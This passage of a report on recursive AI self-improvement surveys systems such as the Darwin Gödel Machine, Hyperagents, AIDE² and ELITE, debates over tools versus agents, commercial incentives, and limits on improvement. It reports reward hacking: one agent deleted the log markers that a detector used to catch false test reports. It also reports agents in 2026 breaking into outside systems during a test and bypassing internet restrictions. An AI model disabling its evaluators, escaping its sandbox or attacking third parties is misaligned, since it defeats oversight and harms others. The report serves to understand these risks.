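The DGM also produced a clear case of reward hacking. Coding agents sometimes report that they have run tests when they haven't, and the researchers used the DGM to try to reduce this. They detected false reports using markers in the agent's logs, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the detector no longer found anything. A conventional agent can also cheat on a test, but one that edits its own code may be able to disable the code that evaluates it. The researchers found the cheating by reading the record of changes, which gets harder as the number of changes grows.

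### Hyperagents

The DGM could not edit the routine that diagnosed failures and wrote instructions. People had written this routine for coding agents. The approach also depended on the tasks requiring the same skills as self-editing. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. A *hyperagent* is a single program made up of a *task agent*, which does the job, and a *meta agent*, which edits the program. The meta agent can see all earlier agents and their scores, and can change any of the program's code, including its own. The rest of the system works like the DGM, with an archive and a fixed rule for choosing parents.

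The researchers, many of whom did the work at Meta, ran the system on two jobs at once. One was predicting whether a conference would accept or reject a research paper. The other was writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards that made the robot walk forwards, but the final test asked for a reward that would raise its body as high as possible. These are the median test scores over five runs:

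| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| DGM adapted to each job by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent throughout | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |

The full system did significantly better than everything else in the table except the hand-adapted DGM, where the difference could be due to chance. Hyperagents therefore roughly matched the DGM that the researchers had adapted themselves. In the robot task, hyperagents almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, while agents from the hand-adapted DGM often found rewards that only made it stand tall.

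The zeros in the paper-review column are misleading because the starting agent failed by answering in the wrong format, not because the language model couldn't judge papers. A coin toss would get half the decisions right on average. An existing AI reviewer, which scored 0.63, is a more informative comparison.

The meta agents also developed ways to track their own work. One wrote code that recorded every generation's scores and calculated whether they were rising. Another kept notes, in which it wrote that generation 55 had been the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a later correction had gone so far that the agent accepted 94% of papers. It proposed combining the strengths of generations 55 and 64.

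To find out whether the meta agents had learned anything general, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a new job, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. They then measured how much more accurate the best grader was than the one it had started from:

| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain in accuracy |
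|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This experiment is close to the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng proposed. An early and a late improver worked on the same starting agent for the same number of rounds, and the late one did far better. The result is the best evidence in this line of work that a system can become better at improving agents and that this skill can carry over to a new subject.

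The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting grader again scored zero because of its output format, so part of the 0.62 came from learning to answer in the right format. When only the task agent came from the earlier runs, the confidence interval for the gain ran from 0 to 0.56, which suggests that one lucky fix can produce most of the improvement. The early meta agents usually failed to find even this fix in 50 rounds, so the later ones had a real advantage, but the test doesn't show how the two would compare on a task without easy faults.

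### AIDE²

Coding agents can also try to improve agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is Weco AI's own account of one such system, AIDE². The company sells a research agent, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score, for example by training a more accurate model. Its tasks cover machine learning, combinatorial puzzles and agent scaffold design, and each task has a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the rewrite only if the average score goes up.

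The design includes a defence against reward hacking. The research agent sees a public score while it works, but the outer loop evaluates it by its results on hidden data, so an agent gains nothing if it learns only to exploit the public score.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the human-engineered one on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of these involved improving the forecasts of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks.

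Weco also measured reward hacking on separate tasks that involved writing low-level code for graphics processors. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-engineered agent. The hidden scores probably helped, since they favour agents whose gains are real. Still, 32% is high for a system that would work unsupervised.

It is debatable whether this run was "recursive". Weco uses the word because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits, but the same human-engineered Weco agent did the editing throughout. The research agent got better at research but took no part in improving itself. The definition used here requires each version to be better at producing the next, and by that definition the main run shows a fixed improver repeatedly improving another agent.

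Srikanth and colleagues tried one of the discovered agents as the editor. Like the human-engineered agent, it produced rewrites that the system accepted. They couldn't determine whether it was a better editor, because the results of both loops were noisy and running enough repeats to find out would have cost too much.

### Improvement without task scores

Running every candidate on a set of tasks is the main expense in the DGM and similar systems. It also rewards agents for fitting those particular tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, a paper from November 2026 with Schmidhuber as a co-author, tried leaving the tasks out. Their method, ELITE, works as follows:

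1. **Propose.** The agent reads its own code, looks for weaknesses and proposes seven different improvements.
2. **Implement.** It builds each improvement separately, starting from the same parent.
3. **Check.** Ordinary scripts discard versions that don't run or lack a required function.
4. **Combine.** The agent compares the remaining versions, decides which changes would work together, and writes a new agent that includes them.
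5. **Accept.** The new agent replaces the parent if it passes a stricter set of checks that it works.

In one case, ELITE combined changes from two versions in the next agent. One version read a command's complete output, and the other reported whether the command had succeeded. Choosing only the better version would have lost one of these changes.

The researchers compared ELITE with the DGM and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. All three began with the same agent and used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These are averages over three runs:

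| | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Candidate runs on tasks | n/a | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | n/a | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Cost | n/a | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The gap between ELITE and HGM on SWE-bench Pro is less than two tasks out of 60. The comparison also favours DGM and HGM, because they used those 60 tasks to guide their search and ELITE did not. On the two benchmarks that none of the methods had used, DGM and HGM hardly improved on the starting agent.

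Scores rose by 26.7 percentage points on the tasks that guided the search but fell slightly elsewhere. The original DGM paper had reported gains that carried over to other language models and programming languages, so whether gains carry over may depend on the model and the tasks. Still, this result makes it hard to accept a large gain on its own as evidence that an agent has become a better programmer in general.

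Ren and colleagues also tried a version of ELITE that tested its seven candidates on some of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one. It scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than ordinary ELITE on the other two benchmarks. They ran this version only once, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

ELITE is "evaluation-free" only in that it doesn't use task scores. The checks that the program runs are still a verifier, and they were essential. Without them, the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro and 45.3% on Polyglot, below their starting scores. But the checks can't be used to tell good agents from bad ones. In one run, six of the seven versions from an early round later scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other scored 3.3%.

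An article in Der Spiegel, drawing on the researcher Zitong Yang, warned that a self-improvement loop may stop after its first round if the AI can't evaluate its own work. ELITE suggests that, for a while, a model can evaluate its own code by reading it instead of using test results. But code is a favourable case, because a program's text shows much of what it will do.

### The fixed language model

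The DGM, Hyperagents, AIDE² and ELITE all changed the scaffold but did not change the language model's weights. According to the survey by Ren and colleagues, scaffold changes are faster and easier to reverse, but weight changes are better at making a gain last across many tasks. Freezing the weights also makes an experiment easier to interpret, because any improvement must have come from the code.

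The language model also limits what the agent can gain. ELITE's experiments give a rough idea of how much depends on the model. The starting agent solved 33.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks with Qwen-3.7-Plus and 60.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Changing the model added 26.7 points, the same gain as the DGM's full run produced for the DeepSeek agent. The improved scaffolds also helped the weaker model less. With Qwen, the best of the three methods reached 50.0%, below the DeepSeek agent's score before any self-improvement.

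A better scaffold can still help a strong model. When ELITE started from a different, well-established scaffold with Claude Opus 5.5, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, and its scores on the other two benchmarks also improved. But editing a scaffold could not have turned Qwen into DeepSeek or DeepSeek into Claude. Companies created those differences by training new models, which takes far more data and computing power.

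Some systems also change the model's weights. *SIA* (2026), from An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, summarises a system from the company Hexo Labs that updates both the scaffold and the weights of an open model, and reports larger gains than either change produced alone. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acts as the meta agent and gives the feedback, so the model whose weights improve does not direct its own improvement.

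### Do the gains compound?

A rising score is weak evidence that a system is getting better at improving itself. AIDE² accepted seven successive rewrites, but a search that learned nothing would also set new records. Suppose 100 agents have scores drawn at random from the same range. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on, so the expected number of new records is

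1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Weco's three runs produced seven, two and four accepted rewrites. The gains on other benchmarks are evidence that the final agent was better than the first, but the number of accepted rewrites can't show that each improvement made the next one easier.

If anything, the improvements seem to level off over time. Five of AIDE²'s seven accepted rewrites came among the first 47 proposals and two among the remaining 52. The pattern is clearer in a run of ELITE that Ren and colleagues analysed. The first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and four more, two of which lowered the score, brought it to 86.7%. Part of this slowdown is unavoidable because the score can't exceed 100%. But the share of remaining failures eliminated also fell, from 54% with the first update to 27% with the next four combined.

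Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test in Hyperagents. They let the transferred hyperagents continue to edit themselves for 200 rounds on Olympiad grading and compared them with hyperagents that started from scratch. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and the new ones 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The transferred meta agents had been far ahead in the 50-round test, where the meta agents couldn't change, but the new ones nearly caught up when they had more time and could edit themselves. This is consistent with there being a few useful habits, such as keeping notes and tracking scores, that any of these agents could eventually discover.

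The researchers also had the experienced meta agent work on an existing grader that people had designed for the job. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. This gain is useful, but much smaller than the gain when starting from an agent whose answers were in the wrong format.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. They suggest that progress might last longer if a system generated harder tasks as its agents improved, or let the agents change how it selects and tests them. Both changes would remove a limit that people now set, but would also make progress harder to measure. For example, an agent that chooses its own tests could raise its score by choosing easier ones.

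## Why would anyone pay for autonomous, self-improving agents?

A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000, which a research group can spend on an experiment. A company that wants to use self-improving agents regularly in its business has to spend far more, and it risks their doing something it didn't intend. It could instead build AI that gives advice and leaves the action to people, which seems safer.

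### Tools that advise and agents that act

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made an early case for this option. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing an institute that studied the dangers of advanced AI, and he complained that it took for granted that such AI would be an agent. He described a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step:

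1. Calculate which action would best achieve some aim, using the data available.
2. A tool then shows the user this action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent carries it out.

Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone. He thought nearly all software could work this way and that people should expect advanced AI to do so too. He was not highly confident, though, that intelligence always divides into these steps.

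Karnofsky also denied that self-improvement requires an agent. Developers could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. If the tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why, and people could automate the safe kinds of collection once they had seen them work. Some people had told him that someone would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He replied that this called for security measures to stop reckless developers. This reply is stronger if reckless developers are rare than if every company has a good reason to become one.

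In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that every company has a good reason to pay for autonomous agents. According to the essay, agents are worth more money than tools because they don't have to wait for people, and they become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from.

### The cost of waiting for a person

The first half of Gwern's argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, then

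overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes. In Gwern's example, a person who causes half the delay in a trading system limits the system to twice its present speed.

The person also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI improves. Suppose an experiment takes nine hours of computing and one hour of a researcher's time. Removing the researcher would save 10% of the time. If the computing becomes nine times faster, the experiment takes two hours, and removing the researcher would save half.

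People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, even a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

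Customers also tend to want a result more than advice about how to get it. Someone who asks for directions, for example, usually wants to get somewhere and would be happy not to drive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, also gives user demand as the reason AI companies are building agents.

But speed is worth paying for only if the mistakes a person would have caught cost less than the time saved. If a check costs $5 and catches one mistake in every 200 tasks, it is worth doing when the average mistake would cost more than $1,000. If the agent improves until it makes one mistake in 2,000 tasks, that threshold rises to $10,000, so there is less reason to check ordinary work. Checking still makes sense where a rare mistake could be disastrous, but companies find it hard to estimate the cost of a disaster that hasn't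 happened yet. Gwern acknowledges that laws and the fear of such disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

### Whether agents also learn better

The second half of the argument is about intelligence. Some examples teach a system much more than others, so a system that picks its own can learn from fewer. Gwern cites a theoretical result in which choosing examples reduces the number needed from about 1/*ε* to about log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the acceptable error.

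Suppose a drug works only above a certain dose, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. A system that is given results for random doses needs roughly a thousand results to find the threshold to within a milligram. A system that chooses the doses can try 500 first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result. Each test halves the range, so ten are enough.

Gwern finds similar choices at every level of a learning system, including which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem, how much to adjust its weights and how to design its network. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also leaves out the effort of building and training the agent. Gwern concedes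 that agents are harder to build than tools and may need much more computation to train.

The drug example gives less support for autonomy than it seems to, because a doctor can give the doses that the system chooses. Karnofsky's tool could recommend one dose at a time and would need the same ten tests. Many of Gwern's other examples happen entirely inside a computer, and a program can choose how much to adjust its own weights without being allowed to send emails or spend money.

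Autonomy matters for learning when the system needs more trials than people could carry out. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so it has to try its best guess, learn from the result and try again, thousands of times. Nobody could have approved every move in AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million practice games. In such cases, autonomy helps the system learn largely because it makes the system faster.

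The history of AI since Gwern's essay is also mixed evidence for this half. He expected networks designed by learning algorithms to beat those designed by people, but in architecture search, choosing designs at random did about as well as several leading methods. Language models acquired most of their knowledge before reinforcement learning, by predicting a fixed collection of text that they did not choose.

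Language models do support Gwern on a different point, because they turned out to be tools that anyone can convert into agents by adding a scaffold. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could lead to an agent. If people ask a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve something, the plan should make good use of all their resources, and the AI itself is one of the most useful.

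### Research without a self-improving agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could come to automate AI research almost completely, but denied that this would require a self-improving agent. He proposed *comprehensive AI services* instead, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, might use extensive knowledge of history and chemistry, but only to translate text.

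In Drexler's version of automated research, some services would propose algorithms and others would prepare data, train models or test the results. Improved components would then be available for the next round. The system as a whole would get better at developing AI, so it could meet this report's definition of recursive self-improvement even though no component rewrites itself.

His economic argument runs as follows:

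1. Before anyone can build an agent that improves itself to superhuman ability, somebody must have AI that is good at developing AI.
2. Developers can immediately use that AI to produce whatever customers want, including agents for particular jobs.
3. They can test, compare and replace separate components more easily than the parts of one opaque system.
4. A general agent that keeps modifying itself would therefore add risk and hardly any value.

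Drexler distinguished three ways for people to be involved in automated research. In *participation*, a person does one of the steps and may hold up the rest. In *guidance*, people set goals and assess results. In *monitoring*, they watch for danger and step in if necessary. Only participation has to slow the work down, so Amdahl's law gives a company a reason to take people out of individual steps, but not to stop guiding or monitoring the research. He thought removing people from the steps would be safe in basic research because a new algorithm doesn't affect the outside world until somebody uses it in a product.

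AlphaEvolve is a good example of research done by services, because separate components propose, score and store the changes. Its savings helped to train the next Gemini without any agent rewriting itself. In AIDE², too, one agent improved a separate agent.

Drexler's prediction about demand has held up less well. He expected strong practical pressure towards specialised components. Companies now use the same general language model to write code, analyse results and review other models' work, probably because they can train one model and use it for thousands of tasks. Drexler expected people to want agents for particular jobs, and he acknowledged that his services could help somebody build a dangerous agent. But the more general the agents customers buy, the less those agents resemble the bounded services he described.

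### Scientist AI

A more cautious proposal comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, wants developers to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and has no goals in it. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It would do research in a cycle:

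1. **Weigh the theories.** The system gives more weight to theories that fit the data and to simple ones. Every extra bit needed to write down a theory halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely.
2. **Choose an experiment.** It looks for the experiment with the largest expected *information gain*, which is the uncertainty about the theories now minus the average uncertainty after the result. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment for which both predict the same result gains nothing. One that is certain to rule out one of them gains one bit.
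3. **Run it.** People carry out the experiment or simulate it.
4. **Update.** The result joins the data, and the cycle starts again.

A Scientist AI would keep no memory from one question to the next, which should make it harder for it to develop plans of its own. But Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone could turn it into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question.

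The commercial disadvantage of requiring human approval, rather than using autonomous agents, depends on how long the experiments take. If a drug trial lasts two years, a scientist who spends a day approving it adds almost nothing to the time. In Karpathy's autoresearch, each experiment lasted five minutes, so a person who took another five to approve each change would have doubled the time, even working around the clock. A company that gave up agents would therefore lose most in computer-based AI research, which is also the work that could lead to self-improvement.

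Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would let companies keep using agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will do harm and block the action if that probability is too high. It would run at machine speed, avoiding much of the delay that makes human checks expensive. But the full Scientist AI was still a research plan when they wrote, and they expected the first guardrails to be adapted language models, which they did not consider perfectly reliable.

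They don't expect Scientist AI to win in the market on its merits. They think competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can change this. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer kind of AI can provide many of the same benefits.

### What automated AI research is worth

AI companies have unusually strong reasons to automate their own research. Few people can do it well, and they take years to train. Bengio and colleagues note that if a model became as good as the best researchers, a company could run many copies of it on the computers that trained it.

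Small improvements are also worth a lot to a company that buys a great deal of computing. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, a saving of 0.7%, the share that AlphaEvolve recovered at Google, would be worth

0.007 × $10 billion = $70 million a year

provided that the company has a use for the extra capacity. If the search for this improvement had cost $1 million, it would have paid for itself in a little over five days. A university laboratory that spends $1 million a year on computing would save $7,000, probably less than the cost of having somebody set up the search. The incentive is therefore concentrated in the few companies that spend the most.

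A saving like this is a reason to pay for automated search, but people can still choose the problem and approve the result. Competition gives companies a reason to remove people from those steps too. Suppose two AI companies review every change their agents make, and each could release its next model three months earlier by skipping the reviews. If one skips them, the other has to do the same or fall behind. Once both have done so, neither has gained a lead and both have lost the protection of the reviews.

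The potential payoff adds to this pressure. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion today. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of success would then be worth $1 trillion. No single company would capture all of that value, but the calculation helps explain why investors might fund a project they expect to fail.

### What investors and users have paid for

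In May 2026, investors put $650 million into Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up led by the AI researcher Richard Socher to build self-improving AI, at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). The company was four months old and had fewer than 30 employees and no released product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

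The start-up Recursive calls AI that recursively improves itself the "fastest path to superintelligence" in an announcement quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Alphabet's venture fund GV, one of its two lead investors, says in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the industry needs new sources of progress to complement training on ever more data. Two other investors, Nvidia and AMD, sell the processors that such research uses, so they may profit from it even if Recursive fails.

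In July Recursive signed a multiyear, $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud (Amazon, 2026). That equals 63% of what it had raised in May. Socher said the system could already outperform years of human optimization and that its advantage would "compound". The funding is good evidence that sophisticated investors take this possibility seriously, but they were betting on future results.

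Evidence from companies that use AI agents is more mixed. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% reported any effect on earnings before interest and taxes, no more than a year earlier. Some firms may have started too recently to see a profit, and the effect may have grown at firms that had already seen one. Still, many companies were evidently paying for agents before they could show a return. These were mostly ordinary business agents, so the figures are only indirect evidence of demand for self-improving agents.

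Software development shows one reason the returns can lag. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Amdahl's law could account for the gap between coding activity and releases. If writing code made up 36% of the work of a release and became 2.8 times faster, while the rest took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%.

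Gwern could cite this result as evidence that the remaining human work is the bottleneck, and that companies will pay to automate it. The downloads are harder for him to explain. Removing every person from software development would produce more releases, but a company earns little from software that nobody wants. AI research is partly an exception because the company uses the results itself. It benefits from a faster training method as soon as the method works, without having to persuade anyone to download it.

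### The pauses of 2026

Commercial incentives don't fully determine what leading AI companies do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training their best models, at least partly, while their rivals continued.

In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testing organisation METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test scored them. The agents affected another company during a test, which counts against Drexler's earlier argument that research could run quickly and safely because its products don't affect the world until somebody deploys them.

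OpenAI then paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. The company stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

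A second pause at OpenAI was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

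These decisions delayed valuable work, so competition doesn't always force companies to continue. They are weaker evidence that a company will act against its own interests, because an agent that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and regulation, and customers have good reason not to buy one that exceeds its instructions. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back an agent that works well, has caused no public incident and would beat a rival's product.

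In February, Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). This is the pressure Bengio and colleagues describe, since a company that is behind or only slightly ahead has the most to lose by stopping alone.

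In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but they don't oblige it to slow down. The other two measures would, but they depend on competitors and governments.

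## What would stop a system from improving itself without limit?

Companies can pause training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. A self-improving system might also run out of improvements while its developers are still paying for more. If each gain is half the size of the last, for example, ability approaches a fixed level, or *ceiling*, and never passes it. A *limit on speed* still allows ability to grow forever. If every new version takes at least a month to build and test, however, ability can't become infinite by any particular date.

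The philosopher Toby Ord lists several possible ceilings on self-improvement in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. Below it are the limits set by the available energy and matter, by silicon chips, and by neural networks. Training data may also lack the information needed to learn some skills, and a poor starting design could stop progress before it reaches any of these limits. A system that stopped at the limits of silicon chips could be far less capable than one that reached the highest ceiling. Ord points out that people often assume an intelligence explosion would reach the highest ceiling, and so picture a system that knows almost everything.

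### Physical limits on computing

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

*kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation takes roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. An operation on two numbers may erase thousands of bits, which makes the real margin much smaller, but it is still large. A computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid this limit altogether.

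Today's CMOS chips will probably stop becoming more energy-efficient well before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that these chips could become about 200 times more efficient. Going further would require a different kind of hardware.

The speed of light limits how well a very large computer can work as one machine. A signal would need at least 42 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, so distant parts would spend most of their time waiting for one another. But nerve signals travel at no more than about 100 metres a second, roughly three million times slower than light. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts that physics probably allows electronic machines to go much further than brains.

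In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter agreed that physics will probably prevent infinite computation in a finite time. But he thought computers were so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet's matter into the best possible computers would still transform the world beyond recognition. He added that engineering difficulties could stop the process much earlier.

### Problems that faster computers hardly help with

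Some problems grow so quickly that extra computing power makes little difference. Choosing the best combination from *n* projects may require checking all 2ⁿ combinations. If a computer can do this for 50 projects in a day, a computer a thousand times faster can do it for only 60, and one a million times faster for 70. A clever method may avoid checking every combination, but most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that many scheduling and routing problems have no method that is always both fast and exact.

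Other problems have no general solution. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues describe a related result, that a program that revises itself a finite number of times is still an ordinary program, so revision alone can't enable it to solve a problem that no program can solve. They conclude that a system can be recursively self-improving and still be unable to improve without bound.

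An agent that accepts only changes it can prove safe faces a further limit from Löb's theorem. But people can't solve these problems in general either, and an approximate answer is often good enough. A system can therefore greatly exceed human ability while remaining far below the theoretical limit. For example, AlphaGo Zero became much stronger at Go than any person, even though it could not have examined every possible position, since there are far more of them than atoms in the observable universe.

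### Whether intelligence has a maximum

Hutter used simple games to explain what a maximum would mean. Noughts and crosses has a strategy that never loses, and a program can easily learn it through self-play. After that, a faster computer makes the program faster but can't make it play better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every possible game would take an impractical amount of computation, so programs can keep getting closer to it without reaching it.

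Hutter defined intelligence in the real world as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He measured it with a score between 0 and 1 that averages an agent's performance over all the environments it might face, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest score. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real systems can only approach its score.

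A maximum score doesn't tell us how much practical improvement remains, partly because the choice of scale can make the same progress look very different. If an agent has a score of *I*, its ability could also be measured as

1 / (1 − *I*)

If a score x is plotted as 1/(1 − x), an increase from 0.9 to 0.99 becomes an increase from 10 to 100, and a perfect score becomes infinite. In Ord's more practical example, a system that fails once in every hundred tasks is 99% reliable and averages 100 tasks per failure. At perfect reliability that number is infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of work. A graph that rises towards infinity is therefore weak evidence of unlimited intelligence.

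Hutter doubted that people are close to the maximum possible intelligence but could not rule it out. Walsh saw no reason to suppose that human intelligence is near the limit, or that the limit must be far beyond it. He pointed out that complicated systems can have limits that don't come directly from physics. For example, a primate's brain size seems to be related to the size of its social group, which suggests that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships.

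The room for improvement probably varies by task. Most adults can already play noughts and crosses perfectly. In Go, people had developed strategy for centuries, yet a program was able to overtake the best players within days. Long-range weather forecasting may leave little room to improve on the best methods because small errors grow quickly. If a forecast's error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise will extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

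### What a closed system can't learn

A lack of information could stop a system from improving long before physical limits do. Suppose a model is trained on 100 tosses of a coin, 60 of them heads. It could generate a million simulated tosses and train on those, and about 60% of them would be heads too. The estimate would look extremely precise, but the simulated tosses would add no information about whether the coin was fair.

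The *data-processing inequality* states this generally. If *X* is something in the world, *Y* is the data about it, and *Z* is anything computed from *Y* alone, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *I* is the amount of information one quantity carries about another. Further computation can preserve or lose information about *X*, but it can't add any. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) applies this to language models that train on their own output. A successor that perfectly reproduced the older model's output would be no better than it. An imperfect copy would differ, but nothing would make the differences improvements.

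AlphaGo Zero improved enormously using only games it played against itself. This is consistent with the argument, because the rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, and self-play worked out consequences of those rules that nobody had been able to calculate. Zenil and colleagues similarly distinguish the information contained in data from what a learner with limited computing power can extract from it. A closed system might therefore make great progress in mathematics, where the axioms determine what can be proved, but it could not discover which of two drugs works better unless the answer was already implicit in its data.

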